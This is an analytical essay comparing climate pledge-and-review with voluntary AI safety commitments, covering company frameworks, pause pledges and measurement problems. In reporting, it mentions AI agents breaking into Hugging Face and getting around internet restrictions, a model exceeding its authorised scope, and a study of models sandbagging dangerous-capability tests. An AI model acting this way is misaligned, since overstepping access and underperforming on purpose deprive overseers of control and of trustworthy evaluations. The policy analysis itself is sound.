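The emissions record cannot show what would have happened without pledges, but laboratory experiments can at least compare groups with and without a review. In *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had people play a game for real money. Players proposed a target for their group, pledged an amount, and then decided how much to pay into a common fund. The fund benefited everyone, but each player could earn more by letting the others pay. In some groups, players could also review one another's behaviour.

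The review led players to set higher targets and make larger pledges in order to look good, but it had little effect on how much they paid. This is a serious problem for the Paris Agreement, which relies on naming and shaming. If governments behave the same way, reviewing their AI safety pledges would produce impressive pledges but change their conduct little.

The kind of promise may matter too. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had some groups negotiate one minimum contribution to a common fund for everyone, while in others each player made an individual commitment, as countries do under the Paris Agreement. Groups with the common minimum cooperated more, whether the experimenters or the players enforced the agreements. Players who accept a common minimum know that it will bind the others too, whereas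 a player who raises an individual pledge gets nothing in return. The AI equivalent would be one test that every frontier developer has to run, rather than thresholds that each company sets for itself.

A game like this leaves out voters. Real governments have to answer to them, and they may care whether their country keeps its word. Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*, using survey experiments with national samples of Americans. They described situations in which the United States had or had not met its Paris commitments, and varied whether other countries criticised it. Foreign criticism increased public support for keeping the commitments.

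Criticism worked best against a country that had partly kept its promise, and less well against one that had done nothing. Even a government that had partly complied could weaken the effect by defending its record. Democrats responded more than Republicans, while criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Shaming therefore seems to work least well on the governments whose conduct most needs to change. The respondents also only stated an opinion, without having to pay a higher energy bill or vote against a party they otherwise liked.

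For *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022) surveyed more than 800 diplomats and other climate policy experts about how ambitious various countries' pledges were and how likely the countries were to keep them. The experts considered the boldest pledges the most credible, and rated Europe highly on both ambition and credibility. The quality of a country's political institutions explained their answers better than the costs and benefits of cutting emissions did.

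These are opinions about the future, and experts may simply trust countries with a good reputation, but their answers fit the survey experiments. A pledge is more believable when a country already has courts, regulators and a public that can hold the government to it. Dannenberg, Lumkowsky and colleagues later found in *Naming and shaming as a strategy for enforcing the Paris Agreement* (2023) that experts also considered shaming most effective in countries with good institutions and strong public concern about climate.

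### How pressure at home works

Melnick and Smith have modelled domestic shaming formally. The basic logic can be put more simply, in an illustration that is not their own formula. A government will keep a costly pledge if:

chance that voters notice a breach × political loss if they do > cost of keeping the pledge

Suppose the political loss from a noticed breach is worth 40 units and keeping the pledge costs 10. The government will keep its pledge only if it thinks voters have more than a 25% chance of noticing a breach. If cheaper solar panels reduce the cost to 4, a chance of just over 10% is enough.

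Researchers struggle to separate the effect of the Paris Agreement from the effect of technology, partly because each makes the other more effective. A pledge that would have failed in 2005 might succeed in 2025 because solar panels have lowered the cost of keeping it, and both the pledge and the panels would have contributed to the result.

An international goal can gain force through a national court, as happened in Germany. The country's 2019 climate law referred to its Paris commitments and set a target for 2030, but left the cuts after that largely open. Young people and others sued, and in March 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court applied the Paris goal under the German constitution and ruled that the law unfairly shifted the burden to later years. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target from a 55% to a 65% cut from 1990 levels and moved the date for climate neutrality from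 2050 to 2045.

### Review bodies in other fields

Governments review one another's conduct on many subjects besides climate. Raiser, Çalı and Flachsland (2022), in *Understanding pledge and review*, drew on research into these reviews for lessons that the Paris system could use. The reviews on human rights and money laundering show how much the design can vary.

In the Universal Periodic Review, UN member states examine one another's human rights records every four to five years. Unlike the expert reviewers under the Paris Agreement, they may criticise the substance of what a government does and recommend changes, which the government can accept or merely note. Every UN member has taken part, but politics affects the reviews. Terman and Byun (2022), in *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime*, found that governments go easier on their strategic partners over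 sensitive issues. Allies of the United States or China might well do the same in a review of AI.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has much more influence. Governments adopt its standards voluntarily, not by treaty. Assessors visit each country, rate it against the same list of requirements and publish the result. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list", which banks and investors read. In an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that being on the list reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its economic output.

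Leaving a voluntary standard can therefore have real consequences if someone outside the agreement acts on the review. The task force needs no power to fine anyone, because banks have their own reasons to avoid risky customers. Insurers, large corporate customers and investors could likewise avoid risky AI developers, but they would first need ratings they could trust and compare, which the White House Accord does not provide.

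### What made pledges effective, and whether AI has it

Domestic support has the best evidence behind it. Where climate pledges have led to action, people in the country usually wanted that action and could demand it through elections, courts or business. Solar installers and electric car makers, for example, profit when a government keeps its pledge, so they lobby it to do so. AI safety has much weaker support of this kind. Campaigners and some researchers press for it, and firms that test models would gain customers from mandatory testing, but these firms are tiny compared with the developers. Support for AI safety also needs to come from people who can influence the developers. Dutch voters can make the Netherlands cut its emissions, but they have little influence over American or Chinese AI developers.

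California has tried to make AI developers' safety promises legally binding. A state law signed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still writes its own framework, as each government writes its own pledge under the Paris Agreement, but the law makes it an offence for a company to break its framework. A million dollars is small for a company with annual revenue in the billions, so the law's effect may depend more on the publicity of a court case than on the penalty.

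Critics of the Paris Agreement most often overlook that climate pledges depend on cheap alternatives to fossil fuels. Frontier AI still has no safe substitute, but some individual safeguards are becoming cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with dangerous weapons. The filters increased the computing cost of running the model by 23.7%. In January 2026 Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked, reported that a new version added only about 1%. A company can keep a promise to use such filters without losing much business, but keeping a promise to delay a model for six months is as expensive as ever, and may be getting more expensive when companies are racing.

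Germany and China made solar power cheap for everyone by creating a large market for it, which suggests that public spending can help even without a treaty. Governments that want AI pledges to hold could likewise pay for research into safeguards and share the results. This would make safeguards cheaper for all companies, including those that have made no pledge. It would help less with dangers for which nobody knows what a good safeguard would look like.

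The evidence for regular reporting is more indirect. In the laboratory, letting the players review one another did little to change what they paid. Outside the laboratory, reports give courts, journalists and opposition parties information they can use. German judges could compare the government's targets with the country's emissions because Germany publishes figures every year, whether they are good or bad. AI developers mostly report when they release a model, in a format they choose. Reports under the White House Accord go to the company's own board, so voters cannot see or react to them.

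## Whether AI pledges have been kept

Anyone checking an AI developer's promises has to rely mostly on what the developer chooses to publish. On that evidence, companies have usually kept promises that required little of them, but several have weakened the most demanding one, to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. In the summer of 2026, however, two of them temporarily stopped some of their work.

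### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the commitments. Some of the eight commitments are very vague. Companies promise to protect children, for example, but the text doesn't say what would count as doing so. The researchers therefore used the text's wording to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point for an indicator if it had itself published evidence by the end of 2024 that it had done what the indicator describes. Two of the researchers separately scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

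The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%.

Some points were easy to earn. All 16 companies got one for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. They also all described what their models can do, which any seller would want to do without a pledge. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but half the companies made no models of that kind and got the points automatically. These points resemble Kyoto's "hot air", since a company could meet the target without doing anything extra.

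Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging either 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir gets no points, as in the paper's text, or full points, as in its table. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 35% on red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk the White House had listed.

These scores measure disclosure, so they can understate or overstate what a company does. A company with good security could score zero for protecting its model weights because describing its defenses might help a thief. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish any evidence. Meta, by contrast, got its point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

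The study also can't show what the companies would have done without the pledge. The same problem arises when a government pledges to build solar farms it would have built anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories report after six months on what they did about each commitment, partly to show whether they changed anything. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments beside its actions.

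### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish a frontier safety framework. The deadline seems to have worked fairly well. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written at the summit, lists new frameworks from Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already had theirs, so at least eight of the 20 companies that eventually signed were on time. National climate plans were due in the same week, and a much smaller share of governments met that deadline.

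By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework and eight signatories had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Many governments also filed their climate plans late, but the UN climate secretariat keeps a public registry of those plans, while nobody is responsible for reminding AI companies that their frameworks are missing.

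A framework can also meet the deadline but contain very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 risk management criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that followed its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

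The frameworks were weakest on some of what the Seoul text specifically asked for. Each company was supposed to say at what point a risk would become intolerable, but all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition. Most also wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps such as pausing development. Readers can't predict from such wording what a company will do, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

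Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that aviation is a demanding comparison, because airlines have had decades to learn from accidents. The study also scores documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework requires.

### Chinese developers

Chinese companies have made most of their promises at home. The 17 companies that signed the AI Industry Alliance's commitments in December 2024 promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 extended the commitments to cover the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed, according to Zhang and colleagues. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it kept the promise.

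These companies face oversight despite the lack of published frameworks. Since 2023 Chinese law has required providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The rules mainly concern content, discrimination and similar harms, and deal much less with the catastrophic risks that frontier safety frameworks address. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a Chinese template for managing those risks, with "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that can stop a model's development or release. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory, which would suit China's existing system of emergency planning better than another round of voluntary pledges.

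### The 2026 ratings

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine developers. Seven outside reviewers graded them on evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic got a C+, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists as 2.66 out of 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. The reviewers told Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to publish a full safety framework, which both companies had promised more than a year earlier.

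The lowest grades were for existential safety, meaning a company's plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's. The highest grade in this category was a C-, up slightly from the previous edition in December 2025, when the grades were all Ds and Fs (Fortune, 2025).

The index also found that several developers had written fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. Over the same period, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had "weakened or voided" their pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The law had encouraged the fuller frameworks, while competition had led the four companies to back away from pledges that would slow them down.

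These grades may reflect the views of those who gave them. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. Mistral, which did not, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers add their own safeguards. The evidence on pause pledges is easier to check than the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework.

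A company's score depends heavily on the measure used. Anthropic scored 80% for disclosing what it had done about the White House commitments, 34% for its framework and a C+ in the index. It ranked in the top two each time, so the ratings are much more consistent on which companies are ahead than on whether any of them is doing enough.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched levels of safeguards to levels of capability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company would pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before they reached the next capability level.

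The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. When the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. Zhang and colleagues record that it therefore activated the next level of safeguards as a precaution, which improved the security of the model's weights and made its restrictions harder for users to get round. This is the clearest case of a frontier safety framework working as intended, though it did not require the company to give up a release.

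On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which drops the promise to pause. The company now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, according to a Slashdot summary of TIME magazine's report. It will delay development only if it believes that it leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Dario Amodei and the company's board approved the change unanimously.

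Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reason in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism. He said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that it made no sense for the company to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". GovAI calls this a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what all frontier developers do and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Kaplan's position matches the AGI payoff table, in which a player does worst by holding back while a rival races. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the timing to a Pentagon pressure campaign, but the company itself cites competition.

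Anthropic can also say that it broke no promise. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. California's new law would not have prevented the change, because it lets a developer revise its framework before departing from it, provided the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

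Anthropic has replaced its promise to pause with a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of its safety goals. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of the risk reports. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, welcomed the reporting but worried that without a clear line, the danger could increase so gradually that nobody ever decides to stop, which he called a "frog-boiling" effect. The reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* told Anthropic to reverse the change.

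The new policy is closer to the Paris Agreement than the old one was, because Anthropic now promises regular reports but keeps much more freedom over what it does. The company also reports more often than governments do under Paris. But the new policy weakens the promise about pausing, whereas the Paris ratchet expects each new pledge to be stronger than the last.

If other developers adopt the new condition, it could also allow two companies that are almost level to keep their promises and continue racing. Each would have promised to delay only while it is ahead, but at most one of them is ahead, and that company may not think it is. Some of the other companies in the index also made their pledges depend on what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues warned in 2025 that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

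### Why some developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI held back several times within three months:

- In August it announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- In late September it said it would stop training, evaluating and running its most capable models with tools, apart from work already halted. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reported the decision.
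- It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks that summer, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

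Incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. OpenAI's August pause came a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the September pause came within days of another agent getting around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models a month before it described its pause. Six months earlier, it had also dropped its promise to pause, so a developer can evidently pause without such a promise.

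Pledges may still have influenced how OpenAI responded. Its April 2025 framework requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. In August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, which is roughly what the framework called for. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with its most powerful hacking abilities restricted.

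The influence of liability is harder to assess. Wildeford explains that negligence law can give a voluntary pledge legal force. Courts often decide whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do, so a safety practice that becomes common through pledges can become the standard for everyone. OpenAI would have had a weak defence if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests revealed the fault and the model had then broken into a customer's systems. An official also confirmed to Reuters in late September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. But legal advice is confidential, so outsiders can only guess how much liability mattered. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to release the faulty model, since few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

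None of these cases is a strong test of a pledge. The August pauses lasted weeks, and the companies had just had serious failures to fix. A stronger test would be a developer with no recent incident stopping because a test result had crossed a threshold, and waiting while its rivals carried on.

### The Antalya AI Pledge

A newer pledge shows how hard it can be to get the main players to sign at all. Turkey, as host of COP31, and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's digital agency, launched the Antalya AI Pledge on 16 November 2026. It covers AI's environmental footprint and the use of AI in climate work, not AI safety. Signatories promise, among other things, to run data centres on cleaner power, save water and report their environmental impact, according to WAM's *COP31’s Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence’s climate footprint* (2026).

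At the launch, the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 specific commitments, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026). After the conference, Discover Magazine (2026) counted 11 governments: Algeria, Andorra, Brazil, Colombia, Germany, Luxembourg, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Korea, Turkey and Uganda. The United States and China were not among them.

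The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign the COP31 AI pledge. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but pointed to its own new target of cutting the carbon intensity of the electricity it uses by 65% from 2019 levels by 2030. Like China's offer in 2009, this target covers intensity, not total emissions. Amazon, Google and Meta belong to a business association that signed, according to Head Topics' *COP31 Launches Antalya AI Pledge and Global Guidance on AI Transparency*, but an association's signature does not commit each of its members.

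The usual explanations for weak AI pledges don't fit this one very well. Electricity, water and carbon all have agreed units. Signing would not oblige anyone to delay a model, and the signatories choose their own commitments. *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge* (2026), an article by The Rio Times' automated newsroom, quotes the pledge text as saying that it creates "no new obligations". Most of the companies with the largest data centres still did not sign. They may see little benefit in signing, or they may not want to draw attention to their growing emissions. The list remains open until the next climate conference, at the end of 2027, so some may still join.

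Evan Tachovsky of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, said in a statement quoted by Discover Magazine that the pledge set the right direction but lacked "accountability mechanisms". Climate campaigners said it would work only if the big American companies joined and it became mandatory, according to The Korea Times. Unlike the AI safety pledges, it has a schedule for reviewing progress. The Rio Times reports that signatories are invited to take stock at every UN climate conference until 2030.

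### Who adds the pledges up

Before each global stocktake, the UN climate secretariat publishes a synthesis report that estimates how all the national plans together would affect world emissions. AI has no such report. Like Climate Action Tracker, the *AI Safety Index* is a private rating that governments and companies can ignore. But Climate Action Tracker can draw on official emissions inventories, whereas the raters of AI companies depend on company documents and on surveys that some companies don't answer.

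A ranking also measures something different from a stocktake. If every developer improved by one grade, the *AI Safety Index* would show progress but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Judging that would require knowing what the frameworks achieve together, including whether a developer without one could cause the harm that the others had prevented. The effects of the twelve frameworks can't simply be added up, because each has its own set of thresholds.

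A modest synthesis report would still be possible. Stelling and colleagues note that METR and Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) have already catalogued what the frameworks have in common, without scoring them. An official version could list which signatories had filed frameworks, which risks each framework covered, and whether each revision made the promises stricter or weaker. Governments could discuss it at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which ITU says will next meet in New York in May 2027.

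## What a target can measure in climate and in AI

The UN climate secretariat can add up national pledges because a tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. AI has no such unit. Regulators and researchers have suggested several substitutes, but a company or country can improve its figures on any of them without reducing the danger.

### From tonnes of gas to degrees of warming

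In 2024 people emitted 38.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry and another 4.6 billion from changes in land use such as deforestation, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026). They also emitted methane, nitrous oxide and fluorinated gases, which trap more heat per tonne. To put all the gases on one scale, scientists convert each into its CO2-equivalent, the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over a chosen period, usually 100 years. On this scale methane added 9.3 billion tonnes, nitrous oxide 2.6 billion and fluorinated gases 1.7 billion. The total was 56.8 billion tonnes, give or take 5.5 billion.

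Scientists calculate the warming from carbon dioxide separately from that of other greenhouse gases. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the warming it causes rises roughly in proportion to the total people have ever emitted. The central estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A country that emits 300 million tonnes a year, roughly Britain's level, therefore adds a little over 0.0001°C each year.

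The same relationship gives the remaining carbon budget, which is how much more carbon dioxide people can emit before warming reaches a given level. Forster and colleagues calculate it for 1.5°C from the start of 2026:

1. Over the decade from 2016 to 2025, human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24°C compared with 1850–1900. That leaves 0.26°C.
2. Other gases, and the loss of air pollution that cools the planet, will add about 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C for carbon dioxide.
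3. Dividing 0.16 by 0.45 and multiplying by 1,000 gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade.
4. People had already emitted 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and effects such as thawing permafrost use up another 7 billion.

These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes. The published budget for a 50% chance of staying below 1.5°C is 130 billion tonnes, which would last a little more than three years at 42 billion tonnes a year.

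The latest estimate, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), came out during the Antalya conference in November 2026. It puts the remaining budget at 150 billion tonnes and 2026 emissions at 43.3 billion, so the budget would last about three and a half years at the current rate. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts the budgets for 1.7°C and 2°C at 510 billion and 1,035 billion tonnes, or 12 and 24 years of current emissions.

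### Disputes inside the carbon count

The budget is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. For the same starting date, January 2026, the Global Carbon Project had estimated 170 billion tonnes, 40 billion more than Forster and colleagues. The IPCC's likely range for the warming from 1,000 billion tonnes is 0.27°C to 0.63°C. Using those two values in the third step gives budgets of roughly 370 billion and 30 billion tonnes. Depending on how well governments cut the other gases, the result could also be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower, which is more than the whole remaining budget.

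There is a long-running dispute over how to count methane because most of it breaks down within about 12 years. Reports under the Paris Agreement count a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on its effect over a century. Over 20 years, the figure would be about 80, and methane emissions in 2024 would count as roughly 27 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide instead of 9.3 billion. Some farming countries prefer a method based on whether methane emissions are rising or falling, since steady emissions of a short-lived gas add little further warming. In October 2025 New Zealand's government used this reasoning to weaken its 2050 methane target from a cut of 24–47% to one of 14–24%.

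Governments and scientists also count land differently. National inventories for 2023 add up to 45.7 billion tonnes, which is 10.6 billion less than Forster and colleagues' total for that year. Trees grow faster when the air contains more carbon dioxide, and governments count this extra growth on any land they manage, while scientists treat most of it as natural. As a result, governments report that land absorbed 3.8 billion tonnes a year over the past decade, while scientists estimate that it released about 5 billion. Analysts have to correct for this difference before they compare pledges with the carbon budget.

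Targets also depend on their baselines. A country that emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 120 million in 2005, and plans to emit 60 million, can advertise the same plan as a 40% cut or a 50% cut. Revising the estimate of past warming by 0.1°C would change the carbon budget for a temperature target by about 220 billion tonnes.

People who disagree on these points can still redo each other's calculations, because they start from the same physical quantities and can see which weight or boundary makes their results differ.

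### Training compute

Training compute is the proposed AI measure most like tonnes of emissions. It has been a fairly good guide to how capable a model is. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in the most capable class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the provider can contest this. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's law on safety frameworks also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

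A common rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU threshold. The developer knows both numbers, and a company that rents out the chips can make its own estimate from the number of chips and how long they run. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month.

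A developer can stay under a compute threshold without making its model any safer. It can use better data, train a small model on the answers of a larger one, or let the finished model work longer on each problem, which doesn't count toward the training total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of leading American models. For the same reason, Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a cap below the compute developers commonly use.

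### How quickly a compute limit wears out

If training methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a developer needs only 1/*g* as much compute to get the same result a year later. After *t* years, a developer within a compute limit of *L* can therefore get results that needed *L* × *gᵗ* at the start. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer could after two years get results that first needed 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP if methods improved threefold each year, or 36 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they improved sixfold.

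Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year, with a range from 1.8 to 5.3.

| Improvement per year | What 10²⁶ FLOP buys after two years, in FLOP at the starting efficiency | Limit needed by then to allow no more than at the start |
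|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (slow end of the range) | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 5.3 times (fast end of the range) | 28 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 36 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

If training efficiency triples each year, a regulator would have to lower a limit of 10²⁶ training operations almost to the EU's present threshold of 10²⁵ within two years to keep it equally strict. Carbon targets don't have this problem, because better technology does not make a tonne of carbon dioxide more harmful.

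Even this wide range may understate the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, but the ability to find flaws in software may improve at a different rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured progress came from methods that work best at large scale, so small models had improved far more slowly. Therefore, no fixed yearly reduction would suit every model. A technical body could instead reset the limit as evidence came in, and the AI Act already lets the European Commission change its threshold without a new law.

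### Dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure the danger more closely, for example by checking whether a model can break into a computer network or help a novice make a pathogen. Finke thinks that limits on capabilities such as self-replication might never need relaxing, because they would capture the risk directly. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that would withstand a developer trying to get round them. In Finke's analysis, the more accurately a condition reflects the risk, the harder it usually is to tell whether someone has met it.

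Developers can run capability tests, and so can outsiders with enough access to the model. A low score may mean the model is harmless or that the testers did not try hard enough, since better instructions and tools often raise scores. A model can also underperform on purpose. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, and both did, while performing normally on harmless questions.

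Tests of safeguards can also mislead. Finke describes a system that people spent 3,000 hours trying to trick into producing harmful answers. Nobody succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the system to the public, several people found ways past every test case within five days.

Even accurate test scores could not be added up like emissions. Cuts by nine countries can make up for a tenth that does not cut its emissions, but a single developer can release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, however careful the others are. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. For misuse of this kind, a global stocktake would have to identify the least careful developer instead of calculating a total. Other harms, such as job losses, would probably add up across companies.

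### Incidents and safety spending

Incident counts measure harm that someone has already noticed. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, as Finke notes. Courts and insurers can estimate the damage, but it is often unclear whether to blame the AI system, its user or its manufacturer. A company can also improve its record by not reporting incidents. A low incident count under a cap on AI development would be little evidence of what would happen once the cap was lifted.

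A simple count of incidents would give a fake celebrity video the same weight as the break-in at Hugging Face. Climate scientists had a similar problem comparing different gases, but they could base the conversion on physics. Governments have no comparable basis for deciding how many fake videos are as bad as one hospital shutdown, so they would have to negotiate the weights.

Safety spending measures effort. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A company's accountants could report the figure, but they would have to decide what to include. Training a model to follow instructions, for instance, makes it both safer and easier to sell. A company could meet the target by relabelling work it already does,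 or by spending the money on research that achieves nothing.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. By the following May, it had dissolved the team doing this research, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Spending figures are disputed in climate policy too. The OECD counts loans as climate finance at their full value, although poor countries have to pay them back. Oxfam estimates that the real value of the support is less than half the official total.

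### When nobody knows where the danger starts

A shared temperature goal can also serve as a warning that exceeding it is dangerous. In 2012, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether such a warning makes people cooperate. Groups in their experiment usually averted a disaster when they knew the threshold for it, but failed when the threshold was uncertain. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made no difference. In a 2014 follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, they looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down.

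In the game reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), players in groups of ten each received €31, of which they could spend €11 on poker chips that stood for emissions cuts. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. As in the pledge-and-review game, the players first made nonbinding proposals and pledges. Ten groups played each version, and where the threshold was uncertain, every number in the range was equally likely.

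| Chips needed to avert disaster | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

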